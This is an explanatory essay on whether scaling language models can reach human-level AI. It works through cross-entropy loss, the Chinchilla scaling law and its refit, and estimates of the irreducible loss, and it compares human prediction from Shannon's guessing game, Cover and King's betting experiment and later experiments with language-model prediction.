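# Can Scaling Alone Reach Human-Level AI? Irreducible Loss and What It Would Take to Approach It

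## What do scaling laws say, and what is irreducible loss?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on trillions of words, adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) to improve its predictions. The average error of those predictions, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text and the amount of computation grow. The curve flattens toward a floor that no predictor can get below, called the irreducible loss. On one reading of this curve, a model close enough to the floor would have to understand most of what people understand when they write, so larger training runs alone would lead to human-level AI. "Human-level AI" here means a system that can do most of the cognitive work that people do, including AI research.

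Some of the evidence on whether scaling alone can reach human-level AI is new. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic, a rival company, released its own loss curve on December 4. Judging what these curves imply requires knowing what loss measures and what it takes to lower it.

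### Loss, worked on one word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over every token of a long text, preferably one the model did not see in training. OpenAI's charts label the same quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

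Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the 1.39 nats for "chocolate" equal exactly 2 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that minus log₂ of a token's probability is the smallest number of bits that can encode it for a recipient who has the same model. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably.

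Neither nats per token nor bits per token allow a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. Bits per byte do, because the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the model:

bits per byte = (nats per token ÷ 0.693) ÷ (bytes per token)

The token "chocolate", with the space before it, takes up 10 bytes, so its 2 bits come to 0.2 bits per byte. A more typical example is a model with a loss of 1.94 nats per token on text whose tokens average four bytes, which is 2.80 bits per token, or 0.70 bits per byte. Another model that predicts the same text exactly as well but cuts it into five-byte tokens has a loss of 2.4 nats per token, which looks much worse but is still 0.70 bits per byte. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) lists this among the obvious obstacles to comparing companies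 by their loss.

The choice of text matters at least as much, because a model's loss is always measured on a particular body of text. Greene ran the open-weight Qwen3 models on English news from 2026, published after the models' release. The 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip, an ordinary compression program, and 8 for the raw text. On *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a partly invented language, the same model needed 1.87.

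### Why part of the loss cannot be trained away

Suppose half the people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate", a quarter with "coffee" and a quarter with "music". A model that assigns exactly these probabilities still can't determine which word comes next in a particular document. Its loss is 1 bit when the word is "chocolate" and 2 bits otherwise, for an average of 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the data. A worse model that swaps the probabilities of "chocolate" and "coffee" averages 1.75 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

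The split holds in general. Write P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's:

loss = −Σ P log Q = −Σ P log P + Σ P log (P/Q) = entropy of the data + KL divergence

Training changes Q but not P, and the entropy depends only on P. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P, so the entropy is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, illustrate this with an "omniscient" algorithm, which knows the data-generating process perfectly. Even this algorithm has a loss above zero, because the process allows several continuations. For example, a reader can't predict a stranger's telephone number in a letter, however much they know about letters.

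Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) named the two parts in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained models on images, video, mathematics problems and captioned pictures, and found that the loss followed a constant plus a shrinking term. They called the constant the irreducible loss and interpreted it as an estimate of the data's entropy. They called the shrinking term the reducible loss and interpreted it as the KL divergence. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, a transformer (the standard design for language models) could match the data's distribution exactly. If it could not, the constant would include any loss the design could never eliminate as well as the entropy. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the irreducible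 loss. For language, even the data from GPT-3 did not allow a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss.

### From the first power laws to Chinchilla

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP). The best-known early ones appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of each quantity when the other two were not limiting it. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

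These formulas have no floor, so they predict that loss approaches zero as scale grows. This is impossible because language has nonzero entropy, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must eventually flatten. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that leaving out the floor also distorts the exponents, because the fit treats a fixed amount of loss as if scale could remove it.

Two years later a group at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results with a formula that does have a floor:

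L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers dispute the value of E, and it applies only to the text and tokenizer of that experiment.

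The group then built a model to test the law. Chinchilla, which gave the law its usual name, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

On this fit, seven eighths of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, and better training could remove at most the remaining 0.25 nats or so per token. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used nearly the same compute on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher, which was too large for its data. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 nats lower, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

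Gopher's balance of model size and data followed the advice of the time. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of training steps over time. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all models and measured losses partway through, which overstated the loss achievable in short training runs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and reports that the Chinchilla result has held up under replication.

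The usual summary of scaling laws is a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

### What each step toward the floor costs

Removing half of the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, because both shrinking terms have to halve. The term for model size halves when N grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, and the term for data halves when D grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6ND and has to grow by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9.

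One might hope to do better by shifting the balance between model size and data. For a developer already at the best balance, that does not help. At the lowest loss for a given budget, a 1% larger model must save exactly as much loss as 1% more data, since otherwise moving compute from one to the other would gain something. In symbols, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio and shrink together as the budget grows. Shrinking both by a factor k takes k^(1/α) times the parameters and k^(1/β) times the tokens. Multiplying the two and solving for the loss gives

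reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where C is compute. With the Chinchilla values the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, about 0.15. Doubling compute removes about a tenth of the reducible loss, and ten times more compute removes about 30%. The table starts from Chinchilla and applies the law three times over.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
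| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| One halving | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.123 | 1.81 |
| Two halvings | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| Three halvings | 32 trillion | 2,400 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.031 | 1.72 |

The factor of 90 is sensitive to the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They found that the DeepMind group's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding in the published exponents added to the error. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that the same paper had used for Chinchilla. The new fit agrees with 20. Its exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, so halving the remaining reducible loss takes about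 49 times more compute instead of 90. Three halvings take roughly 120,000 times more compute, against 760,000 under the original fit. Under both fits, progress toward the irreducible loss by size alone is predictable but takes very large increases in compute.

### The argument for scaling

Expense is no objection if the goal lies close enough. The case for reaching human-level AI through lower loss rests on four premises:

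1. The curve continues: loss goes on falling toward the floor, by roughly the fitted law, at scales far beyond those that anyone has tested.
2. The floor is low enough that a system could not come near it without human-level understanding of what the text is about.
3. A reachable distance from the floor suffices. The system need not arrive at the floor, which would take infinite resources.
4. Nothing essential to cognitive work lies outside what text prediction teaches.

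The claim that the curve continues has the most direct support, since some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured span more than seven orders of magnitude. But the curve is a fit to data and may not hold beyond them. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and they saw a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the lowest loss achievable with it. Their models also trained on less than one full pass through the data, so the formula doesn't cover what happens when fresh text runs out and developers have to repeat it.

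The demand for understanding is in tension with the demand for reachability. Loss is an average, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word or the "of" after "because". Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard inference, and a model gives the right answer there a probability of 1% where a perfect reasoner would be nearly certain. Each such failure adds 4.6 nats on that token but less than 0.005 to the average. Chinchilla's reducible loss is large enough to include more than fifty such failures per thousand tokens. After three halvings, at 760,000 times the compute, it could still include six. A model's average loss could thus be very near the floor while the model still missed much of the difficult thinking in the text. Whether it would depends on the order in which training removes errors, which the scaling law doesn't describe.

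The same arithmetic can also support optimism about scaling. If the last hundredths of a nat depend on hard inferences, small improvements late in the curve may matter far more than their size suggests. Henighan and colleagues found something similar in image models. Larger models fine-tuned to classify images kept getting better at it even after the loss on generating images had begun to level off.

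Besides producing plausible text, a researcher or an engineer has to choose a goal, work toward it for weeks and notice when a plan has failed. Pachocki's view leaves room for further training, since a model's abilities still have to be harnessed. Mowshowitz welcomes loss as a measure but objects that it misses "at least half the picture", because it covers only the first stage of training. Both can be right if later training mostly draws out abilities that the model has already learned from prediction. In that case, reducing loss can contribute most of a system's capability, even though loss is a poor measure of the finished system.

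### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling is enough often mean different things by "scaling". *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how the industry's use of the word has shifted since GPT-3, from parameters, compute and data to data quality, and then to reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Most uses of the word fall into three senses.

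Scaling in the narrow sense means adding compute and data while keeping the same recipe for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The constants of the scaling law don't change, and the table above shows what the added scale requires.

The middle sense also allows better pretraining recipes, including new model designs, training methods and ways of selecting text. These change the constants in the scaling law. Chinchilla's recipe was one such improvement, since it beat Gopher with nearly equal compute. Larger gains would come from larger exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results that suggest 0.5 for both exponents, well above what they measured, and urge future work to raise them. At 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times as much compute instead of 90 times. No recipe can lower the entropy of a given text. Progress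 in this sense depends on new research ideas, and so on who or what does the research.

The wide sense of scaling also includes more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and more time for the model to reason before it answers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning at all. A system can therefore improve through scaling in the wide sense while its pretraining loss stays the same, and the argument for scaling no longer depends on the premise that text prediction teaches everything essential.

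OpenAI's new data plots loss against the date of each model. Raschka wishes for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether a steep drop in 2026 comes from much larger training runs or much better recipes, and only larger runs would be evidence for scaling in the narrow sense.

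## Where is the floor, and can it be measured?

No one has observed the irreducible loss for language, because no model has reached it. Researchers infer it instead. They train models of increasing size, fit a curve to the losses, and calculate where the curve would level out with unlimited parameters and data. That point is usually far beyond their largest model. (In 1951 Claude Shannon took a different route and estimated the entropy of English from people's guesses at the next letter.)

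Three imaginary training runs show how the extrapolation works and why it is so sensitive. Suppose each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, and the losses are 3.00, 2.70 and 2.49 nats per token. The loss fell by 0.30 and then by 0.21, so each drop is 70% of the previous one, which is about the rate in the Chinchilla law. If that ratio holds forever, all the remaining drops add up to 0.49, and the floor is 2.00. Now change the last loss from 2.49 to 2.48. The drops become 0.30 and 0.22, the ratio rises to 73%, the remaining drops add up to about 0.61, and the floor is 1.87. An error of 0.01 in one measurement has moved the floor by more than ten times as much. In symbols,

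E = L₃ − d₂²/(d₁ − d₂)

where L₃ is the last loss and d₁ and d₂ are the two drops. The denominator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in either drop has a large effect. Real fits use dozens or hundreds of runs, which reduces the effect of noise. More runs don't help if the assumed shape of the curve is wrong.

### The conjecture of 1.7 nats

The 2020 scaling laws had no floor, but Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends contradicted each other at large scale. When compute (C) was spent efficiently, loss fell as C^−0.050, while the number of training tokens (D) grew only as C^0.26. But when data was the bottleneck, loss fell as D^−0.095, so with data growing that slowly, loss could fall only as about C^−0.03. Past some point, the compute trend gives a lower loss than the data would allow.

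The two trends cross at roughly 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute (about 9 × 10²³ operations), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. They warned that the numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

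Chinchilla used about two thirds of that compute. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, used more than 40 times that compute, and the losses OpenAI has published kept falling through 2026. The Chinchilla experiments also removed the basis for predicting a crossing, because they showed that data should grow as about C^0.5. Data-limited loss then falls as C^−0.048, at almost the same rate as the compute trend, so the two lines run nearly parallel instead of crossing.

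The level of 1.7 doesn't look like the entropy of ordinary web prose either. Tokens in the 2020 test text averaged 4.3 characters, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.40 nats per character. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured a loss of 0.334 nats per byte for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on web pages from the summer of 2026. The comparison is only suggestive because the texts differ. The near match between 1.7 and Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 is probably a coincidence, since Chinchilla's figure comes from different text and a different tokenizer.

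### Images, video and mathematics

A floor is easier to fit where models come close to it. Henighan and colleagues fitted one curve against model size and another against compute. Both should level out at the same loss, so comparing their floors is a useful check. For photographs, the two floors nearly matched. At 8 by 8 pixels they were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token, where a token is one color value of one pixel. At 16 by 16 both were 2.64, and at 32 by 32 they were 2.20 and 2.21.

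The two estimates agreed less closely for other kinds of data. For video, the estimated floor was 1.01 from model size and 0.95 from compute. For computer-generated mathematics problems, the estimates were 0.28 and 0.14. Henighan and colleagues suggested that weight decay, a training setting that tends to hurt early in training and help later, may have distorted the compute curve.

### Two floors from the same experiments

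Chinchilla's 1.69 became the standard figure for language. Its history shows how much a floor can move even when the formula and the underlying experiments stay the same. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 240 runs they had reconstructed and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They also found the original constants in unrounded form, in comments in the source file of the Chinchilla paper:

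L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The refitted curve falls faster as data grows and levels out sooner. At the scale of a typical run in the experiments, the two formulas can predict almost the same loss, as the table shows.

| Parameters and training tokens | Original fit, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
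| 540 billion, 17 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For Chinchilla, the refit gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats. Only 0.157 nats of that is reducible, compared with 0.247 under the published, rounded constants. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute under the refit, instead of 90, but it lowers the total loss only to 1.90. Under the original fit, one halving lowers it to 1.81, which is below the refit's floor of 1.8172.

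The choice of fit matters even more when estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss. Scaling up Chinchilla to reach a loss of 1.85 takes about 11 times its compute under the original fit and about 6,500 times under the refit. Reaching 1.80 takes about 130 times its compute under the original fit and is impossible with any amount of compute under the refit.

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it minimized the average error across runs instead of the sum, which made every possible improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The same fault produced implausibly narrow error bars. The paper gave one exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

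The refit's standard error for the floor is 0.03, so the two floors are about four standard errors apart. The refit has weaknesses too. The coefficient 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, and the main fit leaves out five runs with very little data per parameter, which had unusually high losses. The standard errors also don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

### A floor near zero

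The estimated floor for computer code depends heavily on the formula used to fit the losses. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code, and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193, which is most of the loss of a good code model. Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, gave a floor of 0.0000008, which is practically zero. The average error was 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.82% for Farseer.

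Luo and colleagues then trained three models with about twice the compute of their largest earlier runs. The best had a loss of 0.2538, compared with predictions of 0.2535 from Farseer and 0.2623 from the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula overestimated the loss of all three models, so its curve probably levels out too soon for code. But doubling the compute is a very small extrapolation compared with estimating the loss at infinite compute. Farseer itself predicts a loss of about 0.06 for a model with 100 billion parameters and unlimited data, and its prediction approaches zero only at far larger sizes.

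Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. A model with a context window of 4,096 tokens predicts the last token from the 4,095 before it. Almost no sequence that long occurs twice, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so almost every one has a single continuation in the corpus and the entropy of its next token is zero.

This argument doesn't carry over to new text. In a file of a trillion fair coin flips, practically every run of 100 flips occurs only once, so by the same reasoning the next flip is certain. A model could memorize the file and predict it perfectly, yet its loss on fresh flips could never be lower than one bit per flip. Luo and colleagues make the argument for a finite corpus, and they accept that an idealized, endless source of text may have positive entropy. But they measured their losses on a company's private code that was not in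 the training data. The relevant limit for such code is the entropy of new programs, in which programmers still choose names, comments and constants that nobody could fully predict.

### A floor for each length of context

Longer contexts do lower the floor, though for a different reason. A reader who has seen only the last three words of a detective story can't guess which name comes next, while someone who has read the whole book often can. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, build a theory of scaling on this effect. Let Hₙ be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. No model that sees n tokens can have a lower average loss than Hₙ, and Hₙ falls as n grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its final value, H∞, as a power law:

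Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

They also assume that the statistical correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, as n^(−β). In a corpus of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use a distant token only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise, which holds up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). More data lengthens the context that a model can use. If this is the main way that data reduces loss, then

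L − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Both exponents are properties of the text, so the theory predicts the slope of the scaling law without being fitted to it. The predictions matched experiments with small transformers on two data sets, one of Wikipedia articles and one of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. γ was about 0.27 for Wikipedia and 0.33 for the stories, so doubling the context removes about a sixth to a fifth of the excess over H∞.

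The theory explains what the floor is but doesn't determine its value. Long contexts almost never repeat, so nobody can find Hₙ by counting what follows them. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained models, which are only upper bounds on Hₙ. They estimated γ from short contexts, where the entropy is still falling steeply and H∞ has little effect on the curve.

### How close are the best open models?

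Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how much disagreement among models reveals about what each has failed to learn. To work out how much of a model's loss is reducible, they had to estimate a floor for each test text. One was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality, which the models predicted with at most 512 bytes of context. They extrapolated from the losses of public models to a working value of 0.593 bits per byte for the floor. The best model they measured, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. If the working value is right, only 7% of Kimi's loss is reducible.

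Assuming that Kimi was already at the floor would have fit the results from their own small models almost as well. Raising the assumed floor from 0.593 to 0.638 increased the typical error of their scaling law only from 0.0193 to 0.0200 bits per byte.

For two other texts, they fitted curves to five model families at once and required all five to share one floor. The table gives the results in bits per byte.

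| Test text | Longest context | Estimated floor | Range | Lowest loss measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.593–0.638 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
| C4, web pages from 2019 | 1,024 tokens | 0.556 | 0.461–0.602 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |
| Web pages from summer 2026 | 1,024 tokens | 0.458 | 0.375–0.481 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |

The top of each range is the lowest loss that any model achieved, because the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has already reached. Without this limit, the curve fit for the 2026 pages would have allowed floors of up to 0.508, above DeepSeek's measured 0.481.

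At the estimated floor, about 5% of DeepSeek's loss on the 2026 pages is reducible, but that share runs from 22% at the bottom of the floor's range to zero at the top. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. Their finding that disagreement between models accounts for a growing share of the reducible loss as models get larger, one of their main results, depends on where the floor is. If the floor is assumed to be zero, the trend reverses in all four public model families they checked.

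### The entropy of text, or the limit of a recipe?

People also disagree about what E would mean if researchers could fit it perfectly. Some read it as the entropy of the text, which no predictor can beat. Others read it as the loss at which one architecture, trained by one method on one data set, stops improving, in which case a better combination of these might reach a lower loss.

The dispute makes no practical difference for scaling in the narrow sense, with a fixed recipe, since the loss can't go below E in either case. It matters for scaling in the middle sense, because new pretraining recipes can get below E if E is a limit of the old recipe, but not if E is the entropy of the text.

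Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Chinchilla refit, has replied that the two readings coincide if the class of models is rich enough. Henighan and colleagues made essentially this assumption about transformers, that with unlimited size and data they could match the true distribution. A simple class that fails this condition is predictors that use only the previous word. Their loss will level off at the entropy of a word given the one before it, however much text they train on. That floor is far above the floor for a model that uses the whole page.

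Transformers are a much richer class, and Barnett's reply is sound as a claim about the limit if training finds the best model in the class. It is less convincing for the fitted values of E, because the same transformers and experiments gave both 1.69 and 1.82, and at most one of those can be the entropy of the text.

A fitted floor can also include loss that doesn't come from entropy. Kaplan and colleagues found that testing a model on a different kind of text from its training data added a roughly constant penalty to the loss. A curve fit would include that penalty in the floor, even though training on more suitable text could remove it.

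Loss that shrinks very slowly causes a similar problem, because it is hard to distinguish from a constant over the limited range of model sizes in an experiment. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. Three models with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, and their combined predictions had a loss of 0.435. The 0.011 difference is reducible, since combining the models removes it. But it shrinks by only 24% to 37% when models become ten times larger, while reducible loss as a whole shrinks by 36% to 51%.

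If any model, of any design, had a loss below a particular value of E on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length, that E could not be the entropy. Outsiders can't run this test for Chinchilla because DeepMind has not released the text. If no model got below E, that would be much weaker evidence that E is the entropy, because the methods needed to build a better model might not exist yet.

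### Why there is no single floor

Even the true entropy depends on which text is measured. Kaplan and colleagues noted that adding a random string to every passage would raise every model's loss by the same amount. Real text contains plenty of nearly random material, such as serial numbers and passwords. If one token in a hundred is a random digit, those digits alone add 0.023 nats per token to the floor. Edited encyclopedia articles will have a smaller share of such digits than a raw crawl of the web.

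Like any loss per token, the floor per token also depends on the tokenizer. The effect of representation can be large. In Henighan and colleagues' tests on photographs, going from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 pixels lowered the floor per token from 3.12 to 2.20 nats, presumably because neighboring pixels in a sharper image are more alike. But the sharper image has 16 times as many tokens, so the floor per photograph rose from about 600 nats to about 6,800.

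Measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the tokenizer's effect, but the loss still depends on the text and the context length. The FineWeb-Edu test used 512 bytes of context, or about 90 words. The floor would be lower if the models were given whole documents. Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. Kimi-K2-Base had a lower loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on FineWeb-Edu, 0.638 against 0.682 bits per byte, but DeepSeek did slightly better on the 2026 web pages.

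Comparing two models on a fixed test set avoids the problem, because the floor is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If a new model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than its predecessor's, it has removed 0.05 nats of reducible loss, whatever the entropy of the text. OpenAI's curves therefore show how much its models have improved, even though the company states that the floor of its test set is unknown. But without knowing the floor, we can't tell whether an improvement of 0.05 nats removed half of the remaining reducible loss or a tenth of it.

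## How well do people predict text compared with language models?

Because the floor is so uncertain, we might compare models with people instead. If a model predicts text as well as a person does, perhaps it also understands the text about as well. Researchers have measured human prediction since 1951, and small models from 2019 to 2021 did better than most or all of the people who took the same tests. The main difficulty is that people can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so every experiment needs a workaround, which affects the result.

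### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, showed a subject the beginning of a passage and asked for the next character, which could be any of the 26 letters or a space. The subject kept guessing until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right for 79 of them, and only eight took more than five guesses. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

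The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text, because anyone with an exact copy of the person guessing could recover the passage by having the copy guess the recorded number of times at each position. But the counts are mostly 1s, so they are much easier to compress than the letters.

Suppose a subject finds 80% of characters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. Two very different texts could produce this record. In one, every character is a choice between two letters with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. In the other, 60% of the characters are certain and 40% are coin flips, half of which the subject wins. The entropy of that text is only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy always lies between two such extremes:

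Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of characters guessed correctly on try i. The game can't narrow these bounds to a direct estimate, because the subject never states how confident they are in each guess (*Express Your Doubts*, 2025).

Shannon's main test used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject, apparently Shannon's wife, Mary, could see about 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The upper bound holds for any guesser. The proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal guesser, and Shannon used rough calculations to argue that it also held for his subject.

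Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits per character came from one subject and 100 samples. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated the game with 683 online workers, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The upper bound on entropy was about 1.41 bits per character for all players and 1.22 for the best 1,000 sessions. When they repeated the calculation on random subsets of 100 sessions, most results fell between 1.12 and 1.47. The average was too low because a small sample misses many of the rare surprises that raise the entropy, so Shannon's figure may also be an underestimate. A weakness of the online experiment is that players could look up the sentences.

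### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, found a way to get probabilities from people. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 possible characters and received 27 times whatever they had placed on the correct one. If a subject starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction bᵢ on the correct character at step i, the capital after n characters is

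Sₙ = 27b₁ × 27b₂ × … × 27bₙ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−(1/n) Σ log₂ bᵢ = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

The left side is the cross-entropy loss, with stakes in place of probabilities, so we can calculate a subject's loss from their final capital. A subject who always bets half their money on the correct character multiplies their capital by 13.5 at every step and has a loss of 1 bit per character. If a subject knew the true probabilities and bet in proportion to them, their loss would converge to the entropy of the text. For everyone else, the loss is an upper bound on that entropy in the long run.

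Ren and colleagues report that twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography, and their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two others bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and had losses of 1.26 and 1.30. In *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Teahan and Cleary (1996) cite 1.25 as Cover and King's bound for the Jefferson text. That is slightly below the best individual score, presumably because it combines several people's bets.

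Each experiment used a single short passage, and scores depend on how well subjects bet as well as how well they predict. A subject who is certain of a character but stakes only 80% on it loses 0.32 bits even if the guess is right. Setting 27 odds for every character is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried the method online, most people gave up before finishing.

### People against models

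For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built two online games that, unlike both earlier experiments, used the tokens that language models predict. The players were staff and advisors of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and members of a Facebook group who were paid to play. The texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

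In one game, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the single most likely next token. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. (Shannon's 80% is not comparable, because most letters fall inside words that the reader has already recognized.)

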